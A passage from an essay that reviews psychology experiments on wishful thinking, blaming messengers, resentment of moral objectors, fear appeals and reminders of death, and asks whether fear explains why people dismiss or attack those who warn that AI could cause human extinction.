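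*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. In one of the first, from 1951, children said whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack in which one card in ten was a picture. Almost half expected to draw one when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point.

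Across 12 groups of participants in games of chance, wanting an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people would predict it (an odds ratio of 2.26). But when researchers asked how likely the outcome was, wanting it made almost no difference, with an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations over nine groups. In a few studies on more natural topics than cards and lights, desire raised people's estimates of likelihood by a small amount (0.20 standard deviations).

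People who must predict one of two outcomes, and have little reason to think either more likely, may guess the one they want. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reported five experiments that supported this explanation. A biased guess doesn't necessarily reflect a biased belief. Someone who answers "no, of course not" when asked whether AI will kill everyone might, if asked for a probability, give the same one as a person with no feelings about it.

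Biased guessing could explain some of the results with tilted patterns too, since the bias was strongest when people had the least evidence. But participants in the shock experiment also rated their confidence, with money at stake, and those ratings shifted about as much as their answers, whereas people who knew they were guessing should have reported 50% confidence. Guessing also doesn't explain why the bias disappeared for gains. The shift in belief was real but small. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

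Krizan and Windschitl also warn that a correlation between what people want and what they expect does not show that the desire caused the expectation. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope could have produced those forecasts, but so could spending time with people who favored the same candidate, or a tendency to support whoever seemed likely to win. For the same reason, a survey that found AI enthusiasts less worried about extinction would not show that enthusiasm had reduced their worry. They might be enthusiastic because they had looked at the risk and thought it small.

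### The dispute over bad news

In a better-known line of research, researchers study how people respond to bad news once they have it. The standard task comes from a 2011 study by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan. Participants estimate their chance of suffering a misfortune, such as a burglary, then see the average rate for people like them, and later estimate their own chance again. Someone who first said 30% might drop to 22% after learning that the average was 20%, but rise only to 33% after learning that it was 40%. Sharot and colleagues found this asymmetry and concluded that people take in good news more readily than bad.

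The critics argue that the method can produce the asymmetry by itself. With misfortunes, good news always means a lower number than the person expected, so anything that makes people revise downwards more than upwards, including a scale with more room at one end, will look like optimism. A fair test is to ask about pleasant events, where good news means a higher number. When Punit Shah and colleagues did so in 2016, the asymmetry reversed, and people responded more to bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, blamed this on two flaws in the design. When they avoided those flaws, they found optimism for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

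Neutral events are another test because nobody has a motive to be optimistic about them. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three preregistered studies with 300 people and found apparently biased updating for these events too. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, could not reproduce it with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They objected that Burton and colleagues had used events with an average probability near 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves more room to revise downwards. They also objected that the pooled results left out a fourth study, with 200 people.

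These are serious objections, but Garrett and Sharot's own data do not settle the matter. Neither their main analysis nor the traditional one showed a bias for neutral events. Under three further methods, people revised upwards more in two and downwards more in the third. This is close to Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer varies with the method of analysis. In their reply, Garrett and Sharot also accuse Burton and colleagues of having "deliberately" chosen a design that they knew would produce false positives, so scientists evidently question each other's motives even when fear of death is not the cause.

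If the asymmetry is real, it may be weak for the kind of threat that AI poses. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports that 604 people given good and bad news about the climate responded more to the good news, but by only 0.16 standard deviations. About 47% favoured good news, 20% treated the two equally, and 33% favoured bad news, the opposite of what the explanation from fear would predict.

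Fear can even make people more receptive to bad news. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told 19 people that they would soon have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. Sixteen others expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did the standard task. The essay writers took in good news better than bad, as people usually do, while those dreading the speech took in both about equally well. Among 28 firefighters in Colorado, those who felt more anxious on duty also took in bad news better.

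These groups are very small, but the result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with tilted patterns. The speech had nothing to do with burglary, so rejecting a crime statistic could not make participants feel better about the speech. In the shock experiment, the conclusion participants could reject was the one that frightened them. An AI warning is more like the shock in this respect. But a listener already anxious about something else, such as a war or a layoff, might be readier than usual to believe the warning.

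### Dislike of the remedy

People can also reject a warning because of what it would require them to do. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies, mostly on environmental problems. They paired a scientific claim about climate change with different policies and asked people whether they accepted the claim. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted an estimate of future warming when the remedy was taxes or regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market policy. Bangor Daily News (2014) reports a wider gap, 17% against 64%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The fourth study found a similar effect on the political left, where supporters of gun control were more sceptical about a crime problem when they disliked the proposed solution.

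Troy Campbell said in a 2014 Duke University announcement that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Both groups of Republicans considered the same amount of warming, so dread of the warming cannot easily explain their disagreement about it. The effect also depended on people's politics, whereas an attractive remedy that made the problem less frightening by making it look solvable should have reassured everyone.

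Here too, distrust of the source could explain the result without motivated reasoning. A Republican who hears a warning together with a call for regulation may infer that it comes from political opponents and so trust it less. Direct replications of the four studies are also hard to find, though a result this well known should have several.

Solution aversion fits the AI debate at least as well as dread does. PauseAI wants to stop the development of a technology that many people enjoy using and that some expect to cure diseases or make them a lot of money. People who hate that idea have a motive to doubt the danger, and would have one even if the danger were mild. If dread causes the disbelief, people should doubt a warning about equally whether it comes with a call for a ban or for private investment in safety research, provided that both seem equally likely to work. If dislike of the remedy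 causes it, belief should depend on which remedy people hear about, and the effect should vary with their politics.

Moral offence can have a similar effect. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 7,040 people read research summaries that were identical except for how morally desirable their conclusions were. Participants who took offence were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible or to deny that science could answer the question. AI risk advocates complain about this sort of dismissal, but here it came from indignation rather than fear. Some people find talk of human extinction offensive, for instance because they think it distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

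### Beliefs about AI

Few experiments appear to have applied these methods to AI. A related paper, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), studied the impressions people form of someone who may have used a chatbot to write a message. Participants thought that people they knew well used chatbots much less than the general population did. The paper suggests that participants may have wanted to think well of their friends, but calls the evidence only suggestive. Participants might also have known their friends' habits, and a belief about friends' chatbot use is very different from a forecast of human extinction.

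A survey of AI experts suggests that disbelief may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety rather than from a motive to disbelieve. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41% of experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Experts who knew the main concepts of AI safety were also somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Reading about the subject may have changed their minds, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. Some of the less familiar experts may have avoided the subject out of fear, but others may just have been too busy to read about it.

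### From a shock in the laboratory to the end of the world

Two features of the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues apply fairly well to AI. The evidence about extinction is highly ambiguous, and ambiguity reliably increased wishful thinking among participants. Most people also have almost no control over what AI companies do, just as participants could not prevent the shock. The researchers leave open whether people would be less biased if they could pay to avert the bad outcome. If so, people might believe a warning more easily when it comes with something useful they can do.

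Other differences make wishful thinking about AI easier. Participants had to report a direction of tilt, which left little to argue about. A forecast about superintelligence rests on a long argument, so people who want to reject it have many places to look for the justification that Kunda says they need. Krizan and Windschitl add that people restrain their hopes when they expect someone to check their predictions. If someone confidently denies that AI will kill everyone and is wrong, nobody will be left to point out the mistake.

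Participants waited at most eight seconds, while people have been hearing warnings about AI for years, and the bias could weaken or strengthen over that time. People may get used to a threat. In the shock experiment, the bias was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, although the difference was not statistically significant. When money was at stake, the bias sometimes grew instead. People also learn more over the years, which could correct a hopeful belief, but Massey et al. (2011) point out that new information can also help people justify the prediction they prefer.

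The comparison with AI catastrophe is weakest on the size of the threat. No experiment can expose participants to a real risk of extinction, and results from stakes of £0.10 and £5 are little evidence of how people respond to far larger ones. An unbearable prospect might cause a kind of denial that small losses never do, but extinction might also be too abstract to cause any dread. Participants in the shock experiment had felt the shock beforehand, so they knew it was real and were uncertain only about which pattern they had seen. Someone who hears about AI extinction for the first time has not yet accepted that there is anything to fear, and if the idea strikes them as science fiction, they can dismiss it without feeling any dread.

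Researchers could test this more directly by paying people to predict something that can be checked within a year, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test of independent research. Everyone would see the same evidence, but one group would first read that such a system could be a step towards human extinction, and another that it would be a commercial curiosity. If dread produces disbelief, the first group should give the system lower odds of passing. The researchers would have to rule out that mentioning extinction simply made the whole text seem less credible, perhaps by showing a third group an equally extravagant promise of benefits.

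## Experiments on how people judge the bearer of bad news

The third claim in the explanation from fear is that dread makes people turn on the person who gives a warning, not just disbelieve the warning. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this, the messenger effect, in which people like someone less for bringing bad news that the person did not cause. The effect is probably real, but it appears even when the news is too trivial to frighten anyone, and it seems to come from a search for somebody to blame.

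### Innocent messengers

People often dislike those who criticize their work, sometimes with good reason, since a reviewer can be biased or careless. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on messengers who were plainly innocent. In the first, preregistered experiment, a research assistant drew a number from a hat and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants won an extra $2 or nothing, depending on whether the number was odd or even. Those who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than the winners did, even though, according to *The Risk of Being the Bearer of Bad News* (Paterson, 2020), they acknowledged that the colleague had no control over the draw.

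*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment that tested whether bad news makes people dislike everyone present or only the person who delivers it. Participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses, one who told them whether a skin biopsy had found cancer and another who was there to schedule a follow-up. When the news was bad, participants liked the nurse who delivered it less, but they didn't like the other nurse any less. Another experiment showed that this effect was distinct from the dislike people feel when they hear something they disagree with.

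John and colleagues think that bad luck makes people want to make sense of what happened, partly by attributing a purpose to whoever is closest to the event. Bad news increased this desire in participants, and when the researchers stimulated it, participants disliked the bearer of bad news more. They also disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected or seemed to make no sense. In one scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee less when another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than when flights were still leaving in the scheduled order.

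Participants often suspected the messenger of wishing them ill. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who later heard from an assistant that they had guessed wrong liked the assistant less and thought the assistant had hoped they would. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* describes a version of the prize draw in which losers were more likely to think the assistant had tried to draw a losing number.

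These results alone can't show that suspicion causes dislike, because people may suspect someone's motives because they already dislike them. The last two experiments therefore varied the messenger's motives directly. In one version, the assistant stood to win money if the participant won. When participants knew the messenger meant well, bad news lowered their opinion of the messenger less.

It is less clear whether kindness helps. Everyday Psych reports that participants still rated messengers poorly when they apologized or expressed sympathy, while Paterson tells insurance brokers that genuine concern makes clients less likely to dislike them. Both could be right if sympathy helps only when it convinces people that the messenger wants what they want.

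No other team appears to have published a replication of the eleven experiments, but related research has found similar patterns. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants who received an unusually bad offer were more likely to think it came from a human, while those who received an unusually good one more often thought it came from a computer. This held even when the human had no money at stake. Participants were also more likely to infer that an impartial person had influenced a gamble when they lost it than when they won. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* cites studies from several settings in which people blamed messengers and saw malign intent in them.

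The main weakness of these experiments is that the reactions were mild. Participants rated a messenger lower on a questionnaire, and in one experiment they also judged the messenger less competent. None of them had to insult anyone, and in the hospital and airport scenarios they only imagined the news. Suspecting a stranger of bad motives is a step towards hostility, but most people who feel a slight dislike for a nurse don't go on to denounce the nurse in public.

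Messengers who learn to expect even mild dislike may hold back bad news. Physicians often make a diagnosis sound less grave than it is, though mostly for fear of taking away the patient's hope. Everyday Psych retells a more extreme example from Plutarch. King Tigranes of Armenia beheaded the first man to report that a Roman army was coming, and after that nobody dared tell the king anything more.

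### Blame without dread

Nobody dreads missing out on $2, so the messenger effect can occur even when the bad news isn't frightening. This supports the third claim in one way, by showing how little bad news it takes to make people think worse of the person who brings it. But it also weakens the case for fear as the cause. If an unwelcome number drawn from a hat is enough, we should expect some dislike of AI risk advocates even from people who aren't frightened by their warnings.

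Dread could still make the effect stronger. Patients may resent the nurse more because a cancer diagnosis is frightening as well as unwelcome. To test this, researchers would need to vary how bad the news was while keeping it equally surprising. Engelmann and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, since a much larger loss barely increased wishful thinking.

The two explanations also make different predictions about how hostility changes over time. If people dislike messengers because the news is unexpected, the first person to tell them about AI extinction should face more hostility than later advocates. If they dislike messengers because the news is frightening, hostility should grow as the warning becomes harder to dismiss. An incident such as the hacking of Hugging Face could make AI warnings both more familiar and more credible, so the first explanation predicts less hostility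 afterward and the second predicts more.

The experiments also did not involve disbelief. Participants who lost the draw knew they had lost and disliked the messenger anyway, so the messenger effect does not depend on rejecting the news. A listener who is certain that AI will not kill anyone has no misfortune to make sense of. On this account, the people most inclined to resent an advocate should be those who suspect the advocate is right.

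### How an AI warning differs

Unlike the number an assistant reads out, an AI risk advocate's forecast of extinction is open to dispute. Listeners who think the forecast is wrong may dislike the advocate for frightening people without cause. John and colleagues took care to separate this kind of disagreement from the messenger effect.

Nobody is to blame for bad luck, so participants in the experiments suspect the person who tells them about it. People who accept a warning about AI and want to hold someone responsible can much more plausibly blame the companies that build the systems, which would put them on the advocates' side. The exception is an advocate who has worked for one of those companies, as Coxon had, because it might be quite reasonable to blame that person for some of the danger.

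The accusations also differ, in that participants in the experiments thought the messenger had wanted them to lose, while the critics PauseAI describes call advocates greedy or deluded. Hardly anyone thinks advocates hope for extinction. Asking about motives also makes more sense with an advocate, who chose to bring the news, than with an assistant, who was only doing a job.

Advocates who believe their own warning expect to die along with everyone else, so they want it to be false as much as their listeners do. They are in much the same position as the assistant who would win money if the participant won, and listeners who recognize this should dislike them less. But this depends on listeners thinking the advocate is sincere, and the accusation that advocates are doing it for money undermines that belief.

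Finally, the assistant didn't ask anyone to do anything. AI risk advocates usually want people to stop doing something, such as building or investing in more powerful systems. If the advocates are right, those who continue are endangering everyone. People can resent that implication even if the forecast doesn't frighten them.

### Resentment of an implied reproach

Monin (2007) discusses what people compare when they meet someone who seems to be behaving better than they are. Someone whose friend spends the evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen might wonder whether volunteering is the right thing to do. Or they might already think so, and wonder why the friend has the willpower to do it when they don't. An engineer whose colleague quits an AI company over safety could ask either question. The second is likely to be more uncomfortable, because the engineer can't answer it by finding a flaw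 in the colleague's argument.

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people react to someone who refuses on principle to do what they have just done themselves. In the first study, participants who had made a speech against their own views disliked a person who refused to make one, while people who had not been asked to speak preferred the refuser to someone who complied.

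Another of the studies used a line-up of burglary suspects, arranged so that the obvious culprit was the only African American. Participants judged a supposed earlier participant who had either accused this suspect or refused to choose and called the task "offensive". Participants who only observed preferred the person who refused, but those who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked that person for refusing.

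Their dislike was related to a belief that the refuser would not like them. It was also weaker when they had a chance to affirm something they valued about themselves. This suggests that they were protecting their self-image, which is hard to explain by fear of a future event. (Some psychologists think self-esteem also protects people against the fear of death, so the two motives may not be entirely separate.)

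Participants in the line-up study might have felt bad about accusing the suspect before they heard of anyone refusing. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, avoided this problem by studying what meat-eaters think of vegetarians. Most meat-eaters have eaten meat since childhood without worrying much about it. Minson and Monin use "do-gooder" for anyone who departs from the majority on moral grounds, whether or not the majority is wrong.

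In their first study, 47 students who ate meat rated people's morality from −3 (extremely immoral) to 3 (extremely moral). They gave themselves 1.60 on average, but thought vegetarians who saw what they ate would give them −0.47. They rated vegetarians 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. Asked for three words they associated with vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "crazy". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

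Experience, rather than defensiveness, could explain that correlation. Someone whom vegetarians have lectured about meat will expect them to feel superior, and will also think of the word "preachy". To address this, the second study randomly assigned 255 meat-eaters to answer questions in one of two orders. One group said how vegetarians would judge them and other meat-eaters before rating vegetarians, while the other group rated vegetarians first. Participants who first imagined being judged gave vegetarians an average of 3.79 on a seven-point scale where higher scores are worse, compared with 3.62 from the others.

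The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint. Part of the difference may come from the choice of traits. Two of the nine traits in the score were judgmental and conceited, and participants who had just imagined vegetarians looking down on them would naturally have had those in mind. However, those two ratings would each have had to rise by about three-quarters of a point to produce the whole difference by themselves.

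Meat-eaters also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14. The vegetarians rated it at −0.33, which is still somewhat negative.

People may make a similar assumption about critics in general. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* reports an experiment in which 34 participants received negative feedback on selfish decisions they had made. They thought the feedback was less unfair when the critic claimed to be trying to help. Critics who gave no reason seemed about as unfair as those who claimed moral superiority, although a study this small could easily have missed a difference. As in John and colleagues' work on messengers, it helped when people knew that the speaker meant well.

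AI risk advocates often openly reproach people, which the vegetarians in these studies did not have to do. Coxon's post, for example, in effect accused AI developers of knowingly risking billions of lives. A developer who thinks this accusation is false would have good reason to be angry, and that anger can be explained without a psychological defence.

People do not always resent moral objectors. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting findings about objectors in organizations, including research suggesting that an objection can win approval by reaffirming values the group shares. An employee who objects on safety grounds might therefore be better received at a company that takes safety seriously, at least by colleagues who don't feel accused.

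### Who should attract the hostility

If listeners are looking for someone to blame, we would expect them to turn on anyone who brings bad news, but if they resent a reproach, we would expect them to turn mostly on people whose conduct shames them. The table applies this distinction to four kinds of people in the AI debate.

| | Disliked as a bearer of bad news? | Resented for an implied reproach? |
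| --- | --- | --- |
| A journalist who reports the warning without taking sides | Yes | No |
| An executive who gives the warning but keeps building AI | Yes | Very little |
| An engineer who quits on principle but predicts no disaster | No | Yes |
| A campaigner who gives the warning and demands a ban | Yes | Yes |

If dread of extinction explains the hostility, people should be roughly as hostile to journalists who report the warning as to campaigners, because the news is equally frightening whoever brings it. The messenger effect predicts roughly the same. If people attack campaigners and leave journalists alone, dread is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. But a fair comparison would need campaigners and journalists who were equally prominent and insistent. Campaigners also want policies that many people dislike, and Campbell and Kay's experiments suggest that this dislike alone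 can make people resist a warning.

The explanations also differ on who the attackers would be. Extinction threatens everybody, so dread could turn anyone against the messenger. In Monin and colleagues' studies, only people who had taken part in the task disliked the person who refused, while onlookers admired the refusal. If the same holds for AI, people who build the technology, invest in it or perhaps use it every day would be hostile, and everyone else would be largely sympathetic.

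More hostility inside the industry would not prove that reproach caused it. Insiders also have salaries to protect, and some know enough about AI to have better reasons than most people for rejecting the argument. Researchers could test whether reproach is the cause by asking engineers to write about a value that matters to them before they read a colleague's resignation letter. If they resent the letter as a reproach, the exercise should soften their opinion of the colleague, as it did for participants who had accused the suspect. It should make little difference to engineers who worry about their pay or simply think the colleague is wrong.

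### Attacking the person instead of the argument

Minson and Monin also found a result they had not expected. At the end of the second study, they asked participants how much they supported eating meat, on a seven-point scale. Those who had imagined being judged before rating vegetarians scored 4.92. Those who rated vegetarians first, and imagined being judged just before the questions about meat, scored 5.15. A separate group of 37 people who were not asked to imagine being judged scored 4.85.

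One interpretation is that criticizing vegetarians relieved participants' discomfort at being judged, so they had less need to defend eating meat. In Minson and Monin's terms, participants who had "shot the messenger" may have felt less urge to "burn the message" too. Hostility would then be a substitute for disbelief, whereas the fear explanation treats it as a consequence of disbelief. After calling an advocate a crank, a person might be a little more open to the advocate's argument.

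The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 4.92 and 5.15 was statistically significant only after Minson and Monin adjusted for how participants had rated vegetarians, and that adjustment is questionable because the experiment had changed those ratings. They call their interpretation speculative. Within each group, the participants who rated vegetarians most harshly also tended to favor eating meat the most. If the AI debate works the same way, someone who insults an advocate is still more likely than most people to reject the argument.

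## Experiments on frightening warnings and reminders of death

People felt some dread in the experiments with tilted patterns but had nobody to blame for it, and the experiments on messengers, which did give them somebody to blame, caused little dread. Research on frightening health warnings and on reminders of death studies fear and hostility together, and each field has a theory in which frightened people turn on someone else. The evidence for the theory about health warnings is mixed, and the best-known prediction of the theory about reminders of death failed when 21 laboratories tested it.

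### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains why some fear appeals fail with a theory called the extended parallel process model. A person who hears a warning goes through up to three steps:

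1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest and do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether they can avert it. This depends on whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they think they can avert the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the risk or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

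The model is the closest established theory to the claim about AI because it includes the last of these reactions. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students' Social Distancing* (Roberto, Zhou and Hommadova Lu, 2021) calls this reaction message derogation, or criticizing a message or its source. For example, someone might say that a warning exaggerates the threat, or that the people behind it are deliberately manipulating the audience's feelings.

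In the model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their sense of what they can do about it determines whether they react constructively. Someone with a moderate sense of control becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems insurmountable. Then they stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing their fear. Someone who thinks nothing can be done does this from the start.

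An ordinary person who takes AI extinction seriously is close to that second case. Witte lists radioactive waste, nuclear fallout and DNA technology among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to control, and superintelligence would fit on that list. The model therefore predicts much avoidance and denial about AI, and some disparagement of the people who warn about it.

The model also predicts that people who see no real threat won't react defensively. In 1988 US health and environmental officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they didn't think the gas endangered them. The indifference towards AI that Wiggins describes looks similar. A critic who sincerely considers AI extinction science fiction should be indifferent too, so the model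 can't easily explain why such a critic would attack people who warn of it.

The theory can also be used against the advocates. One of Witte's examples of fear control, in which people manage their fear instead of the danger, is "angry protests" by people who live near a nuclear reactor. By that standard, a PauseAI march outside an AI company would also be a defensive response. The marchers would answer that they are trying to stop the danger. Whether they are right depends on whether protest works, and an observer who doubts that it does could dismiss the march as fear control.

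### Whether frightening messages backfire

If fear usually made people reject a warning, more frightening messages would be less persuasive. Researchers have tested this by pooling many experiments. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) did so, and *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) summarizes its main results in French. The largest analysis is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015). *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria and found only six suitable experiments. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined which kind of reassurance helps.

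The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for Allen and Witte are approximate conversions from correlations.

| Analysis | Evidence | What the experiments measured | Effect of a more frightening message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.2 to 0.3 towards the advice |
| Allen and Witte | The same articles | Defensive responses | 0.4 more defensive |
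| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 towards the advice |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | Behaviour | 0.31 towards the advice, but only when people felt able to act |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | Larger when the message said the remedy worked |

On average, frightening people makes them somewhat more likely to accept a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when the message said that people could do something about the threat, and 0.21 when it didn't. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and they did not find the critical point that Witte's model describes. In 21 samples, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3).

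Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think such analyses are too generous. They say a fair test of the theory has to vary both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, then measure behaviour rather than stated intentions. In the six experiments that met this standard, they found that the threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. They recommend frightening people only when a pilot study shows that the campaign also makes them feel capable. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, likewise concludes that telling people how to cope does more good than telling them about the danger.

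Kok and colleagues repeated these criticisms in 2018 and provoked several replies. Brewer (2018) pointed to pictures on cigarette packets, which raised smokers' intentions to quit from week to week. Such pictures may become less effective after months or years, so many countries rotate them. AI risk advocates have no obvious equivalent to rotating the pictures, because the outcome they warn about, human extinction, stays much the same.

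Single experiments can show much worse results for frightening messages than the averages do. Among those that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella with 555 people found that a frightening message had no effect when it gave people little reason to think they could act (−0.01) and a large effect when it gave them good reason (0.81). In two small experiments, with 22 and 42 people in the relevant comparison, a frightening message that offered little hope backfired by more than half a standard deviation. So the two camps mostly disagree about whether a warning without a remedy does a little good or none. Neither has shown that such a warning generally causes disbelief, as the fear-based explanation requires.

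It is also unclear what an AI warning should say about the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when people were told that the recommended action would be effective, but not when they were told that they were capable of taking it. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, however, treats people's confidence in their ability to act as especially important. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, an advocate should spend more time arguing that an international pause would work, and less explaining how easy it is to write to a politician.

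Both conclusions come mostly from research on health, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by quitting smoking. No individual can stop AI development. Only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but 13 samples are a small base for predicting how people respond to a danger that only governments and companies can remove.

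### Fear and disparagement of the source

Frightening messages could increase both persuasion and hostility, and the averages for attitudes and behaviour wouldn't show the hostility. Allen and Witte's finding in the second row of the table is more relevant. More frightening messages also produced more avoidance, denial and resentment of being pushed, and this effect (a correlation of 0.20) was slightly larger than the effect on persuasion.

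A frightening message can both persuade people and make them defensive because it affects people differently. Those who became more defensive tended to be less persuaded (a correlation of −0.18). People were also a little more defensive when the message did less to convince them that they could act (−0.11). These results fit Witte's model and are the best evidence from health research that fear leads some people to resist a warning. Still, the correlation between how frightening the message was and how defensive people became was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences in defensiveness.

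Defensiveness is not the only possible explanation for this result. Readers who call the more frightening version of a message exaggerated or manipulative may be right, because researchers filled it with gruesome pictures and vivid language to scare them. Similarly, a listener who says that an advocate is trying to frighten people about AI could be defending against fear or describing the speech accurately.

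When researchers measure how afraid people feel, the link between fear and disparagement mostly disappears. Roberto and colleagues surveyed 164 American students in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 lockdowns. The students rated how much the information they read online about the virus frightened them, whether they tuned the subject out, and whether they agreed with statements like "the information provided about the coronavirus online is exaggerated". More frightened students were slightly less likely to tune the subject out, and no more likely to disparage the information. Students who thought social distancing was easy and effective were less likely to do either.

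The survey can't rule out that fear led students to disparage the news. Those who already thought the news was exaggerated would have been less frightened by it, which could hide such an effect. But other studies have had inconsistent results. Roberto and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which Lucy Popova found seven studies of whether fear causes defensive reactions. Two supported the idea, two contradicted it and three had mixed results.

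Calling a warning exaggerated is criticism rather than hostility. A researcher who measures message derogation may combine the two, and could then report that fear makes people derogate a warning even if nobody said anything bad about the person who gave it.

Frightening messages arouse some anger. Allen and Witte describe a 1996 study of AIDS advertisements in which people mainly felt fear, but also surprise, anger and sadness. They might have been angry at the advertisers, the disease or a government that had done too little.

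People who are defensive at first may still be persuaded in the end. *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk* proposes that the defensive thinking a threat provokes helps a fear appeal work. If so, someone who responds to an AI warning by looking for flaws in it could be on the way to accepting it. This would fit PauseAI's observation that people often start with ridicule and become frightened later, but it is very different from the claim that fear keeps them in disbelief.

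An experiment on AI could test whether hostility to those who warn of catastrophe comes from fear or from dislike of the remedy. Everyone would read the same forecast of extinction, followed either by evidence that a treaty could prevent it or by evidence that nothing could. Participants would then rate both the forecast and its author. If people disparage the author to control their fear, evidence that a treaty could work should improve the author's ratings. If they dislike the treaty, as Campbell and Kay's experiments on unwelcome remedies suggest some would, the same evidence should lower the ratings, mainly among opponents of regulation.

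### Reminders of death

Terror management theory predicts hostility more directly. People know they will die, and according to the theory, they control the resulting terror by believing in a worldview, such as a religion, a nation or a set of political values. The worldview gives their lives meaning and lets them feel part of something that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their worldview and treat anyone who threatens it more harshly.

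In an early test, *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989), judges who had been thinking about their own death recommended harsher bail terms for a prostitute than other judges did. The judges were reacting to someone who had broken a moral rule. An AI risk advocate is more like a person who criticizes what others believe. In the classic experiment on how people treat such a critic, participants chose how much hot sauce the critic would have to eat.

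In *Terror Management and Aggression*, McGregor, Greenberg and colleagues (1998) asked people to write about either their own death or another subject. Each participant then encountered someone who had or had not disparaged their political views, and decided how much hot sauce that person would have to eat. Participants believed they were helping to test a product, according to In-Mind's *Penetrating the Circle of Death*. Those who had written about death gave especially large amounts to people who had disparaged their politics.

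In two further studies, participants who wrote about death and then had a chance to express a negative opinion of the critic gave no extra hot sauce. Those who had a chance to give hot sauce first did not express a more negative opinion. McGregor and colleagues concluded that insulting someone and hurting them serve the same psychological purpose. In the fourth study, the other person had made the participant drink unpleasant juice, and thoughts of death did not increase retaliation. They increased it only against someone who had threatened participants' beliefs, so a general bad temper can't explain the results.

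If these findings are sound, they are the strongest evidence in psychology for the third claim in the explanation from fear. A warning of human extinction is a reminder of death. It can also threaten a worldview, as when people who believe in technological progress hear that it may kill them. And it removes the usual consolation that one's nation, religion or family will live on, because extinction would end those too.

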